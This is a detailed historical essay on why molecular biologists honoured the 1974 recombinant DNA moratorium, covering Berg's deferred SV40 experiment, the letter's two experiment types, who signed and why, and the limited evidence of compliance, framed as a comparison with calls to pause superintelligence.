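# Why scientists kept the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium, and how superintelligence differs

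## Why did biologists begin to worry about joining DNA?

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources in a test tube, usually so that a living cell will copy it. The signers had no legal power to enforce the pause. It began with a press conference on 18 July 1974 and ended on 27 February 1975, when an international meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California replaced it with safety rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed".

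Most open letters don't change what the people doing the work do. If biologists really did stop in 1974, something about the letter that asked them to, or about the people who received it, must have been unusual. Calls to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, now raise the same question of what makes researchers comply.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice, which gives others little reason to believe or follow it. A "costly signal" is an act that requires a sacrifice that wouldn't be worthwhile to someone who didn't mean it. A cook who tells guests that the oysters are fresh is engaging in cheap talk, since a cook with bad oysters would say the same thing, but eating a plateful first is a costly signal. Whether the 1974 letter was more than cheap talk depends partly on what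 its signers had already given up. For Berg, that story starts three years earlier, with an experiment in his own laboratory.

### Cutting, joining and copying

A bacterium keeps most of its genes on one large chromosome, but many bacteria also carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside the cell. Plasmids mattered to doctors before biologists used them to splice genes, because many carry genes for antibiotic resistance and pass from one bacterium to another. They are useful in the laboratory because a cell will copy a foreign gene inserted into a plasmid along with the rest of the ring.

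To do that, the biologist has to cut the ring open with a restriction enzyme. Bacteria use these proteins to chop up the DNA of invading viruses, and the useful ones cut only at a particular sequence of DNA letters. EcoRI, from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, cuts at a sequence of six. With four possible letters at each position, a given run of six turns up by chance about once in 4^6 = 4,096 letters, so EcoRI leaves pieces long enough to hold a few genes. It also cuts the two strands of the double helix at slightly different places, which leaves a single-stranded tail of four letters at each end. The tails all match, whatever organism the DNA came from, so two pieces will stick together when mixed. A second enzyme, DNA ligase, then seals the joint.

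Cloning is the copying step. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, describes how his Stanford laboratory cloned DNA in *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. Calcium chloride makes the cells take up DNA. The experimenter then spreads them on a plate containing an antibiotic, where only cells that have acquired a plasmid with the right resistance gene survive. Each survivor grows into a clone, a colony of identical cells that all carry the same added piece of DNA.

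*E. coli* was a concern because it also lives in the human gut. Berg's laboratory planned to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. Unlike a spilled chemical, which becomes diluted, bacteria can multiply. If a laboratory worker swallowed some carrying SV40 genes, they might settle in the intestine, multiply there and pass to other people. The viral genes might then get into human cells and turn some of them cancerous.

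Nobody had evidence for the last steps of that story, and there was some evidence against them. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, but researchers found no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received it. The first step was more plausible. Berg (2000) recalled in *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* that biochemists of the period sucked virus solutions into glass pipettes by mouth and poured leftover *E. coli* down the drain. When Berg later had the laboratory staff's blood tested, almost everyone had antibodies to SV40.

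### The experiment Berg put off

Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells and whether the gene would work there. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, began working to join SV40 to a plasmid that carried three *E. coli* genes for digesting the sugar galactose. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined the laboratory in December 1970, planned to put the same hybrid into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy SV40 genes for study. In June 1971 Mertz took a course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and told the class about the plan. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), a history based on archives, quotes her telling them that the group was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering".

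One of the instructors, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was appalled, and on Monday 28 June he telephoned Berg, the one person who could stop the experiment. Pollack objected that Berg was putting the genes of a tumor virus into "a bug that grows in your gut", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a chronology by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, the first attempt at an open letter on the subject. In an extract printed in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb 2022), they proposed that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity without regard to consequences. They never sent the letter, because they feared that James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, would take it as criticism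 and retaliate.

Berg remembered thinking at first that the objection was "stupid" and "bunk", and told the magazine Discover that he had been annoyed enough to tell the caller to go to hell. But he knew Pollack well, and started asking other people about it. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had thought about germ warfare, said the danger was possible and the responsibility was Berg's. At a summer school in Erice, Sicily, about eighty people argued over the plan until midnight. Berg wanted to talk about health hazards, while the young Europeans in the room wanted to talk about engineering human beings, according to a 1978 book by John Lear quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

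Mertz made up her mind sooner. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a course that covered the misuse of gene manipulation, and she told Berg that she would not continue the project. By the end of 1971, Berg had decided to postpone it. Jackson had by then made the hybrid molecule, which Yi calls the first to combine DNA from two totally unrelated species, but nobody in the laboratory put it into bacteria or animal cells.

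Accounts differ on what Berg gave up. In the 1997 interviews for the oral history, Berg insisted that growing the hybrid in *E. coli* "wasn't in our mind at all" when Pollack called. That is hard to reconcile with what Mertz told the class, and Cohen points out that Berg and Mertz have both written that they wanted to do it. The documents are probably more reliable than Berg's memory after twenty-six years.

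Berg's laboratory also gave up less than the usual account suggests. Jackson had already accepted a job at the University of Michigan, and Berg suspected that the laboratory would not have held off if Jackson had stayed. The bacterial half of the plan might well have failed anyway. As Cohen notes, Jackson's method cut the plasmid inside a gene it needed to copy itself, so the hybrid would probably not have multiplied in *E. coli*. But nobody knew that in 1971, and the strength of a sacrifice as a signal depends on how large it appears at the time. Berg also shelved the step into animal cells, which was the purpose of the project. He regarded that step as easy, and hardly anyone had seriously objected to it. Giving it up seems a real loss, if a modest one.

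For a while this one decision was enough to reassure Berg's critics. Jackson's method needed several purified enzymes and people who knew how to use them, and the Stanford biochemistry department had both. The critics reasoned that if Berg's group would not do the experiment, nobody else could.

### The first Asilomar meeting

Berg had asked Pollack to help organize a conference on the hazards of tumor viruses, and it met at Asilomar from 22 to 24 January 1973. About 100 scientists came, nearly all American. The organizers did not invite the press, though they later published the proceedings. This first Asilomar meeting was mostly about the safety of people already working with animal viruses, and Fredrickson found no mention of recombinant DNA experiments in the proceedings.

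Much of the discussion concerned viruses that had recombined spontaneously. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had been studying hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections, and some of these hybrids could reproduce on their own. Lewis had hesitated to give out samples unless the recipients acknowledged the hazard and agreed to precautions. In August 1971 Watson, whom Lewis had never met, came up to him after a talk and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples a month later, but he kept pressing his superiors to require a signed understanding with each shipment, and the NIH eventually took such precautions. A biologist who held back in a competitive field could face this kind of pressure.

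The experts at Asilomar went through the known viruses and could not show that any of them caused cancer in humans. They recommended safety hoods, better laboratories and regular blood samples from staff, but disagreed sharply about how much caution was justified when they knew so little. Berg said in closing that doing less would be playing "Russian roulette" with the health of people who relied on scientists' judgment. Francis Black of Yale, whom Yi quotes, argued against this kind of reasoning. He said precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer, and that even five or ten deaths might be small compared with the lives saved. Lewis came away less worried about laboratory viruses.

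### An easier method

By then joining DNA had become much easier, so Berg's restraint was no longer enough. Boyer's laboratory had isolated the enzyme EcoRI in 1972 and gave samples to others. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, showed that it cut the SV40 ring at only one place. Mertz, working with Ronald Davis of the same department, then found that the cut ends were sticky. Jackson had needed months and several enzymes to build artificial tails onto his DNA, but EcoRI made tails just by cutting. Anyone could now take two DNAs, cut them and mix them, as Berg put it, and "presto, a recombinant DNA".

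In early June 1972 Mertz used the new method to make the SV40 hybrid again, this time very efficiently. When she reported it at Cold Spring Harbor that August, someone asked whether she had put the molecules into *E. coli*. She answered that she had sterilized them in an autoclave instead because of the possible hazard. She arguably sacrificed more than Berg did, since he was an established department chairman with other projects, while she was a graduate student who, in Yi's judgment, had a very real chance of being the first to demonstrate gene cloning.

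Boyer and Stanley Cohen were the first to do it. They met at a conference on plasmids in Honolulu in November 1972 and sketched the experiment there. Cohen was studying how plasmids collect resistance genes and wanted a clean way to take them apart, and Boyer had the enzyme. Shortly after New Year, they cut up a large plasmid carrying resistance to several antibiotics, let the pieces rejoin at random, put the mixture into *E. coli* and picked out bacteria that could survive the antibiotic kanamycin. Then they turned to pSC101, a small plasmid from Cohen's laboratory that EcoRI cuts only once and that carries a gene for resistance to tetracycline. They spliced the kanamycin gene into it, and by March 1973 they knew that the method worked, because bacteria that took up the combined plasmid resisted both drugs.

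Yi observes that the suspension of work on SV40, a tumor virus, unintentionally left an opening for Boyer and Cohen to develop cloning with nonviral DNA. One laboratory's restraint had shifted the leading work to another laboratory at Stanford, and Cohen said virtually any laboratory with modest skills could use the resulting method.

### The Gordon Conference

Boyer told other biologists about the result at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampton, New Hampshire, from 11 to 15 June 1973. Gordon conferences are informal week-long summer meetings where specialists discuss work in progress. Time's *Doomsday* puts the attendance at about 140. Cohen had wanted to keep the result private until publication, but Boyer described it near the end of his talk on the fourth day. Bill Sugden, a biologist in the audience, said that they could now join any DNAs they wanted to.

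That afternoon Edward Ziff and a colleague from the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, asked the two chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained. Singer and Söll put the discussion at the start of the Friday session, and within about half an hour the people still there had voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science, and to its Institute of Medicine. They also agreed to publish the letter.

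In an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the version that *Science* printed in September, such molecules "may prove hazardous". This small change matched what the biologists knew. Ziff also stressed, in an article that The Spectator (1973) reported that October, that the risks were still hypothetical and that nobody had tested them.

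Singer and Söll requested a study committee, which might recommend "specific actions or guidelines". They did not ask anyone to stop, and the work sped up. Morrow and Boyer discussed cloning frog DNA at the same conference that voted to express concern. By October, they and Cohen had frog genes multiplying in *E. coli*, the first animal genes copied in bacteria. Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz's project and chose frog DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to raise safety objections. Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished and was upset because it meant his group had lost its priority in gene cloning.

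Philip Handler, the Academy's president, passed the letter to its new Assembly of Life Sciences. The Assembly's executive committee asked Singer who should lead the study, and she suggested Berg.

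## What did the 1974 letter ask, and of whom?

The Academy wanted only advice on how to respond to the Gordon Conference letter. Berg did not want to give it alone, so he invited a few people, mostly from the first Asilomar meeting, who had thought about such risks before. Seven biologists met at MIT on 17 April 1974: Berg, Watson, David Baltimore of MIT, Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins, Sherman Weissman of Yale, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, and Richard Roblin, who had written about gene therapy in *Science*. Singer could not come. Berg had chosen people who knew tumor viruses, but none of them worked with antibiotic-resistance plasmids, and this gap in expertise soon caused trouble.

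The group first settled on an international conference for the following February, where people making hybrid DNA could describe their plans and argue about which experiments nobody should do. They then realized that February might be too late. The frog experiment suggested that biologists could now clone DNA from any source, and people all over the world were calling Cohen to ask for pSC101. One idea under discussion was to put the gene for tetanus toxin into *E. coli*. Some callers planned the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg told Time that he was "really shocked". Researchers were also about to try splicing herpes virus DNA into a plasmid. According to Fredrickson, Berg remembered Zinder saying that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. The pause began as a way to hold back a few experiments until scientists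 could discuss them at the conference.

### What the signers asked scientists to put off

The result fills one page of *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues took up the old worry about *E. coli* in the human gut and added that it swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA put into it might spread widely "with unpredictable effects". They made four recommendations:

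- Scientists throughout the world should join the signers in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The signers called this request the most important.
- Scientists should carefully weigh any plan to join animal DNA to the DNA of a plasmid or a bacterial virus.
- The director of the NIH should consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the new molecules and write guidelines.
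- Scientists from all over the world should meet early in 1975 to discuss how to deal with the hazards.

Type 1 experiments involved building new plasmids. The letter asked biologists not to make any that might carry genes for antibiotic resistance or for producing a bacterial toxin into bacterial strains that lacked them. It also asked them not to combine resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics on one plasmid, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature. When one antibiotic fails, a doctor tries another, and a bacterium with a new combination of resistance genes might survive both.

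Type 1 therefore covered only experiments that would give bacteria a resistance or toxin gene they didn't already have. Putting the tetanus toxin gene into *E. coli* was covered, but using pSC101 to clone a harmless gene in *E. coli* was not. Although pSC101 carries a tetracycline-resistance gene, some *E. coli* already had that resistance. Without this exemption, cloning would have stopped.

Type 2 was simpler and stricter. It covered linking any part of an animal virus's DNA, whether or not the virus caused tumors, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus. It had no exemption for combinations found in nature, and it ruled out making the molecule even if nobody put it into a cell. Mertz was careful by the standards of 1972 when she made her SV40 hybrid and then sterilized it, but under the 1974 letter she would have had to stop before making it.

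Scientists could go on cloning frog DNA in pSC101 during the pause. Using the same enzyme, plasmid and bacterium to clone SV40 DNA instead was a Type 2 experiment, which the letter asked them to defer.

The signers also had some concerns about experiments with animal DNA, such as frog DNA. They noted that many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumor viruses whose genes are made of RNA, so a random piece of frog or mouse DNA might include something like a tumor-virus gene. But they asked only that such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly", which a biologist could satisfy by thinking briefly about the risks before going ahead. Presumably they were less alarmed by a gene that might be present than by one that certainly was. It may also have mattered that Boyer, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness, another Stanford biochemist, were already cloning frog or fruit-fly DNA, and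 that several other groups planned to follow.

Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist who had wanted signed conditions on his hybrid viruses, learned how narrow the request was before the letter appeared. In June 1974 he heard Baltimore read the statement at a tumor-virus symposium at Cold Spring Harbor and thought it meant that biologists would stop using the joining technique entirely. A few hours later a member of the committee told him that they would still be free to use it to study the genes of higher organisms. Lewis wanted a halt to all work with plasmids that can multiply in bacteria that colonize people, until a broader group with no stake in the research had judged the risks. That would have stopped the frog and fruit-fly experiments and nearly everything else people were doing with pSC101.

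The signers also did not ask biologists to stop growing or mapping the tumor viruses themselves. They did not mention the engineering of human beings, which the young Europeans at Erice had wanted to discuss. Berg later said that the signers saw the matter as a public health issue, and agreed that this weakened any claim that they had shown an unusually high ethical standard.

In their last paragraph, the signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experimental data existed, and that complying would mean postponing, or possibly abandoning, some worthwhile experiments. Cohen said in interviews recorded in 1995 that none of the signers would have considered publishing a scientific paper based on such conjecture (*Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, 2009). That seems right, though a warning needs less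 evidence than a scientific paper. If the signers had waited for data on whether *E. coli* with SV40 genes could harm people, somebody would have had to make the bacteria first.

### A narrower draft and four more signers

The proposal that came out of the MIT meeting was much broader than the published letter. Cohen recalled Baltimore telling him the next day that the group wanted a moratorium on tumor-virus hybrids and on using any antibiotic-resistance gene or plasmid in any cloning experiment. Taken literally, that would have stopped gene cloning for the time being, since pSC101 was a plasmid with a resistance gene and nobody yet had a working substitute.

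Cohen told Baltimore that the group had no expert on resistance plasmids and should keep to tumor viruses. He agreed that nobody should use the method to create new combinations of resistance genes, and pointed out that he already required this of anyone who wanted pSC101. But he saw no hazard in using a resistance gene as a laboratory tool in bacteria that already had it. He then telephoned Boyer and complained that the committee was about to propose a moratorium on "exactly the type of experiment that we've done and published".

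Cohen began drafting a separate letter for himself and Boyer that would defend the use of resistance genes and plasmids in cloning while warning against new combinations. Specialists who read it, including the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, thought it made sense. When Berg heard about it, he called Cohen, said that separate letters would be "a little bit silly", and suggested that Cohen and Boyer sign his. Cohen agreed on condition that he could accept the recommendations. After several rounds of rewriting, they had a section on resistance that "everyone could live with". Berg then invited two more Stanford colleagues who worked with recombinant DNA, Hogness and Ronald Davis. Davis was turning the bacterial virus lambda into an alternative to pSC101.

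Berg gave a different account in 1997. He remembered that when he brought the outline back from MIT, Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Hogness "immediately wanted to have their names associated" with it. Asked why, he said he didn't know. He did not mention a rival letter or a quarrel over plasmids.

Both men were speaking more than twenty years later, and each gave an account that favors himself. The printed text supports Cohen's. Type 1 exempts bacteria that already carry the genes and combinations that already exist in nature, which is very close to what Cohen says he asked for. The first seven signers included no specialist in resistance plasmids and probably would not have thought of both exemptions themselves. On either account, the four joined after the meeting of 17 April, while the letter was still a draft, most likely in the spring of 1974. The text was final by the middle of June.

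Cohen and Berg gave similar reasons for adding the extra names. Cohen thought Berg wanted the scientists who could do the experiments to show that they accepted the moratorium. Berg said that with their names the letter would have "more impact, more acceptance". Three of the letter's four endnotes cite recombinant DNA experiments, published and unpublished. The signers whose work appears in those three notes are Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Hogness, and none of the seven people who met at MIT is in them. If only the seven had signed, they would have been asking for restraint mainly from other people, two of whom had been preparing to object in print.

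The committee narrowed its restriction on antibiotic resistance from every resistance gene and plasmid to new hosts and new combinations because Cohen would not otherwise have signed. This is also the best evidence that the committee kept its list short so that colleagues would accept it, though it does not prove that the seven set out to write a list the whole field would accept. Cohen's objection was partly scientific, and he also had his own research to protect. But Berg did resist making the list longer afterwards. Roy Curtiss, a plasmid specialist at the University of Alabama, proposed additional classes of experiment, Types 3 and 4, and Berg complained that virtually no experiment would escape them.

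Eleven Americans signed the letter, which was addressed to scientists everywhere. Four of them were at Stanford, and a fifth, Boyer, was an hour away. Groups in Britain and France were developing lambda for cloning, as Davis was, but nobody from either country signed. Sally Smith Hughes, the historian who interviewed Cohen, brought up an accusation made at the time that Stanford just wanted to control things so it could continue its own research.

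Berg's group had begun as informal advisers, but once they had settled the draft, the National Academy of Sciences suggested that they submit it as the report of a committee of its Assembly of Life Sciences. The signers could then write that they were acting on the Assembly's behalf and with its endorsement. Fredrickson thought that this endorsement and the stress on an international meeting helped soften the impression that "a gang of seven" American scientists, eventually eleven, had acted on impulse.

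### When would the pause end?

The signers stated the condition for ending the pause twice, in different words. In the first recommendation, they asked scientists to wait until the hazards "have been better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing the new molecules from spreading, so either knowledge or containment would be enough. In the closing paragraph, they asked scientists to wait until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards "and some resolution of the outstanding questions". This version has two requirements, but both are lax, because a failed attempt would still count and people could reach "some resolution" by taking a vote.

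Suppose that in the autumn of 1974 a laboratory had bred a strain of *E. coli* that died as soon as it left the flask, but nobody had tested whether bacteria carrying SV40 genes could harm an animal. The pause could end under the first wording, because adequate containment existed, but arguably not under the second, because nobody had tried to evaluate the hazard. A biologist eager to start could therefore choose to follow the first wording.

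A more serious gap was that the signers did not say who would decide. On a strict reading of the letter, each biologist could conclude that the methods in his own laboratory were adequate and go ahead. The NIH advisory committee was the obvious judge, since the signers wanted it to evaluate the hazards and find ways to prevent spread, and the pause depended on both. But the committee was slow to start. In December the National Institutes of Health (1974) explained to Berg that supporting the coming conference quickly had been easy because that decision was entirely its own, while setting up the committee was more complicated.

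*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* called for a conference but did not make it the end of the pause. The meeting was meant to review scientific progress and "further discuss" the hazards, and Berg seems to have thought of it as the earliest point at which people might resume. But it was the only thing in the letter with a time attached, and when the organizing committee met at MIT on 10 September 1974, it settled on an almost complete program for three and a half days in February. A biologist who had put off an SV40 experiment in July now knew that he would probably learn in about five months whether he could go ahead.

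The conference also brought together the people who would decide whether to end the pause. Five of the letter's eleven signers served on the organizing committee with Singer, and Berg drew up the final list of guests, nearly all of them scientists involved in the research. When Baltimore opened the meeting, he reminded them that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the official summary by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), lists whether to end the pause among the questions the participants took up.

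So some of the people whom the signers had asked to stop would decide when everyone could start again. This was a weak safeguard for the public, because most of them wanted to get back to work. But it probably made the request easier to accept, since a biologist who agreed to wait was not giving a politician or a rival discipline the power to make him wait forever.

### The announcement and the first objections

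The Academy announced the letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974. *Nature* printed a version the next day, and *Science* followed on 26 July. The Academy's journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), also published it that month. Cohen learned of the press conference only a day or two beforehand, when Berg mentioned it to him, and he told Berg it was a mistake. He argued that scientists who worked with known pathogens did not call in reporters to talk about stopping, so people would think recombinant DNA was more dangerous than any of those pathogens.

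Cohen thought the headlines proved him right. The signers had asked for a delay in two kinds of experiment, but some headlines announced a halt to all genetic experimentation. Two months earlier, in May, *The New York Times* had presented the frog experiment on its front page as a possible source of new drugs and, as Cohen remembered it, had not mentioned hazards. The scientific information had hardly changed since then.

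Even careful readers could misunderstand what the letter asked. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained in 1975 that the signers had written as if saying no had no drawbacks. Berg suspected that Dyson had seen only the version in *Nature*, and sent him the one from *Science* so that he could read the last paragraph, where the signers acknowledged that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. Berg added that the signers had asked people to wait and had never said no.

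The letter drew protests from many scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the early critics did not all object to the same thing. Lederberg, who had told Berg in 1971 that the danger was possible, called the main thrust of the committee's work "entirely commendable". But in *DNA Biohazards*, a memorandum to the director of the NIH that August, Lederberg (1974) objected to statements that self-regulation had little or no precedent in science. If that were true, he argued, the public would conclude that scientists had until then behaved like "mischievous little boys" throwing firecrackers into gasoline tanks. As counterexamples, he cited the early bacteriologists' handling of very dangerous microbes and the space powers' formal agreements to keep their spacecraft from contaminating other planets. He feared that such careless talk would lead to a "smothering blanket"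 of rules far beyond what the problem required.

In a letter in the October issue of the journal *Genetics*, a scientist in the microbiology department of the Scripps Clinic in California argued that biologists should copy the methods laboratories already used to work safely with natural pathogens, rather than accept another bureaucracy. This was reasonable for people who knew those methods, but many of the biochemists then taking up gene cloning did not, and Berg gave their inexperience as one reason for the moratorium letter.

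Ephraim Anderson, who directed the Enteric Reference Laboratory in London, knew far more about gut bacteria than most of the signers. He and Berg debated the subject for a BBC television program broadcast in September. Berg quoted a passage from one of Anderson's reviews about *E. coli* that carry resistance plasmids. Anderson answered that he had been writing about fresh strains from animals, which compete far better in the human intestine than K12, the strain that most laboratories used. K12 came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. The signers had argued that *E. coli* was risky because strains of it commonly live in people, and Anderson was pointing out that K12 might not be one of those strains. This weakened their case, but even a strain that soon died out might first pass its plasmid to a hardier one.

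Anderson (1974) complained to Berg in October that the BBC's editing had turned a serious public issue into "a piece of entertainment". By then he had accepted an invitation to Asilomar and joined a committee that the International Association of Microbiological Societies had formed in Tokyo in September to monitor work with hybrid plasmids.

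## Was the pause honored, and how would anyone know?

The usual account is that every biologist complied. Berg and Singer (1995), who had both helped organize the Asilomar conference, gave the best-known wording of this account in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, a three-page article for the conference's twentieth anniversary. They wrote that the pause "was universally observed" despite "widespread consternation" about what it ruled out, whether the fears behind it were valid, and how the signers had announced it. They gave no evidence that everyone had complied and named no laboratory that had stopped.

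The National Library of Medicine probably took its wording from Berg and Singer, since it uses the same two words and also puts the protests first and the perfect compliance second. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, also reports universal compliance but relies on Berg and Singer's article for it. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow (2012), in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 "Affair"*, wrote that scientists "called for, and observed" the moratorium, but he was an insider too. He had read Cohen's rival letter in draft in 1974 and then worked on the plasmid report for Asilomar. The four sources are therefore closer to one claim by two organizers, supported by a participant.

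Insiders' testimony is still some evidence of compliance. Berg was at the center of the correspondence about the pause and would have been among the first to hear of a breach. But he and Singer also argued in 1995 that scientists had benefited from acting openly and prudently, and a breach would have undermined that argument. Grace went beyond their article. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore, drew heavily on *Genetic Alchemy*, the 1982 history by Sheldon Krimsky, who was critical of Asilomar, and still concluded that everyone had complied. If she had come across an accusation, she would have had good reason to report it. Berg and Singer cite no independent evidence, such as an inspection, a survey of laboratories or dated notebooks.

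Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but that doesn't prove that nobody did, or that the letter made people stop. A laboratory could have quietly cloned a piece of herpes virus in November 1974 and never told anyone. Even if every laboratory complied, the letter would have changed nothing if none of them had wanted to do the experiments anyway.

### Evidence from August 1974

The most useful evidence dates from the six weeks after the press conference, before anyone had a reputation for successful self-regulation to protect.

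On 6 August Roy Curtiss, the Alabama plasmid specialist who wanted more classes of experiment on the list, sent the eleven signers a sixteen-page letter. A copy, catalogued as *Letter from Roy Curtiss III to Paul Berg et al.* (1974), survives among the papers of Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist who joined the committee organizing Asilomar. Curtiss at first agreed to the voluntary pause. Berg replied on 19 August that he knew how hard it was to put off an experiment one had worked toward when the reasons for waiting were still uncertain, which suggests that Curtiss was postponing an experiment of his own. Curtiss had neither written nor signed the letter in *Science*, so his agreement is some evidence that the pause extended to at least one laboratory outside the group.

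But Curtiss was probably not typical. He thought the signers had asked for too little, so any work he put off may have gone beyond Types 1 and 2. A biologist who planned to ignore the pause was unlikely to write Berg sixteen pages about it. Agreeing in August to wait also cannot show what anyone did in January. Curtiss later came to think that genetic engineering in K12 was harmless, and pressed the NIH to relax its rules.

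The other evidence is an unsigned memorandum of 27 August, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), almost certainly by Cohen. The writer describes the conditions he set before sending anyone pSC101, and Cohen said in his oral history that he alone gave the plasmid out. The writer also quotes from the memorandum that Lederberg had written four days earlier and copied to Cohen, Berg and two other Stanford colleagues. Cohen was probably writing to Berg, because the recipient was about to discuss the pause in England.

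Most of the memorandum is reassuring. Cohen knew of no scientist who had broken the conditions attached to the plasmid, though he admitted that he could not enforce them once it had left his laboratory. He agreed with Lederberg that scientists are generally law-abiding and follow many such restraints without fuss. But he noted "very few instances", known to both him and his correspondent, of scientists who "may have been prepared" to do experiments that both men considered potentially hazardous.

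Cohen wanted to show that scientists could regulate themselves without outside rules, so he had no reason to invent people who might not. That makes the exception more believable than the reassurance around it, but it is frustratingly vague. He did not say who these scientists were, whether they had begun anything, or whether they were still prepared to go ahead after the letter came out. They may have been some of the callers whose plans for tumor-virus genes had shocked Berg that spring. Cohen said only that they were prepared to do experiments, and he did not accuse anyone of breaking the pause. He also could not have known how it would turn out, since 184 of its 224 days were still to come.

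### How many laboratories had something to stop?

A great deal of recombinant DNA work went on throughout the pause, and the signers did some of it. Later writers often make the halt sound much bigger than it was. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, a teaching case for ethics courses, writes that the leading experimenters suspended "their work with recombinant DNA". Fredrickson likewise writes that scientists resumed the "genetic experimentation" they had stopped.

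In October 1974 Alain Rambach and Pierre Tiollais in France and Noreen and Ken Murray in Britain published altered forms of the bacterial virus lambda that could carry foreign DNA. Davis's laboratory at Stanford soon followed with hybrids of lambda and DNA from higher organisms. That December, *Cell* published Hogness's work on cloning fruit-fly genes in pSC101. Davis and Hogness had both signed the letter, and none of this work violated its terms, since lambda infects bacteria rather than animals. Yi reports that Stanford also applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, but the signers had said nothing about patents.

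The number that matters is how many laboratories had planned or begun a Type 1 or Type 2 experiment by July 1974. Nobody seems to have counted at the time. Cohen recalled that few people could do this kind of work then. A year after the letter, he wrote in *The Manipulation of Genes* that workers in "several laboratories" had used the cloning method. The known candidates for the forbidden experiments are one group about to put herpes DNA into a plasmid, whoever was discussing the tetanus toxin gene, an unknown number of callers with tumor-virus plans, and possibly Curtiss. Some may be the same people. Cohen's phrase "very few instances" is consistent with fewer than ten.

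At a rough guess, between five and fifteen laboratories in the world had such an experiment planned or under way, and perhaps a few dozen could have started one by the following February. Berg invited about 150 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries to Asilomar, mostly because they worked in the field, but many of them studied viruses or bacteria without splicing genes, and some came from the same institutions.

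Cohen kept a record of everyone to whom he had sent pSC101, and on 5 September 1974 he sent a list of the recipients so far to Richard Roblin, another signer. Comparing that list with what the recipients published in 1975 and 1976 may give a better estimate of how many had virus or toxin work waiting.

Even that would miss some Type 2 experiments, because not all of them required pSC101. SV40 DNA copies itself in monkey cells, so a virologist with EcoRI, ligase and the DNA of two animal viruses could have made a forbidden molecule in an afternoon or two without asking Cohen for anything.

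### What would have given a breach away?

The signers set up no inspections or register of experiments, and they did not ask anyone to report. The NIH advisory committee, the obvious body to receive a complaint, first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the pause ended. A breach could therefore come to light only in the normal course of work in the field.

A violation would most likely have come to light through publication. Scientists get credit for a discovery by being first to report it, with enough detail for others to check, and Fredrickson remarks that a scientist who has made one "can usually be counted on to make it known". A biologist who secretly cloned a tumor-virus gene would have gained little from it without reporting it, and a paper on the experiment dated November 1974 would have revealed that the work was done during the moratorium.

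But the pause was short compared with the time it took to publish a result. Cohen and Boyer knew in March 1973 that their method worked, and their paper appeared in November. The frog experiment had succeeded by October 1973 and was published the following May. At that pace of seven or eight months, a scientist who cloned SV40 DNA in September 1974 would have published in about April or May 1975, after the pause had ended. Journals usually print the date they receive a paper, so a careful reader might have noticed that the work was done during the pause. But the scientist could have held the manuscript until March and not said when the work was done. By waiting, the scientist would have lost some of the lead that made cheating attractive, though probably not all of it.

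Suppliers could also have noticed signs of a violation. Until the autumn, anyone who wanted to clone in a plasmid had to get pSC101 from Cohen, so he knew who had it and roughly why they wanted it. He said he kept a record of recipients partly as ordinary laboratory practice and partly so he could reach them if the plasmid turned out to be a problem, but the record was not a check on how they used it. By the end of the year, researchers could also use lambda, which they could get without dealing with Cohen.

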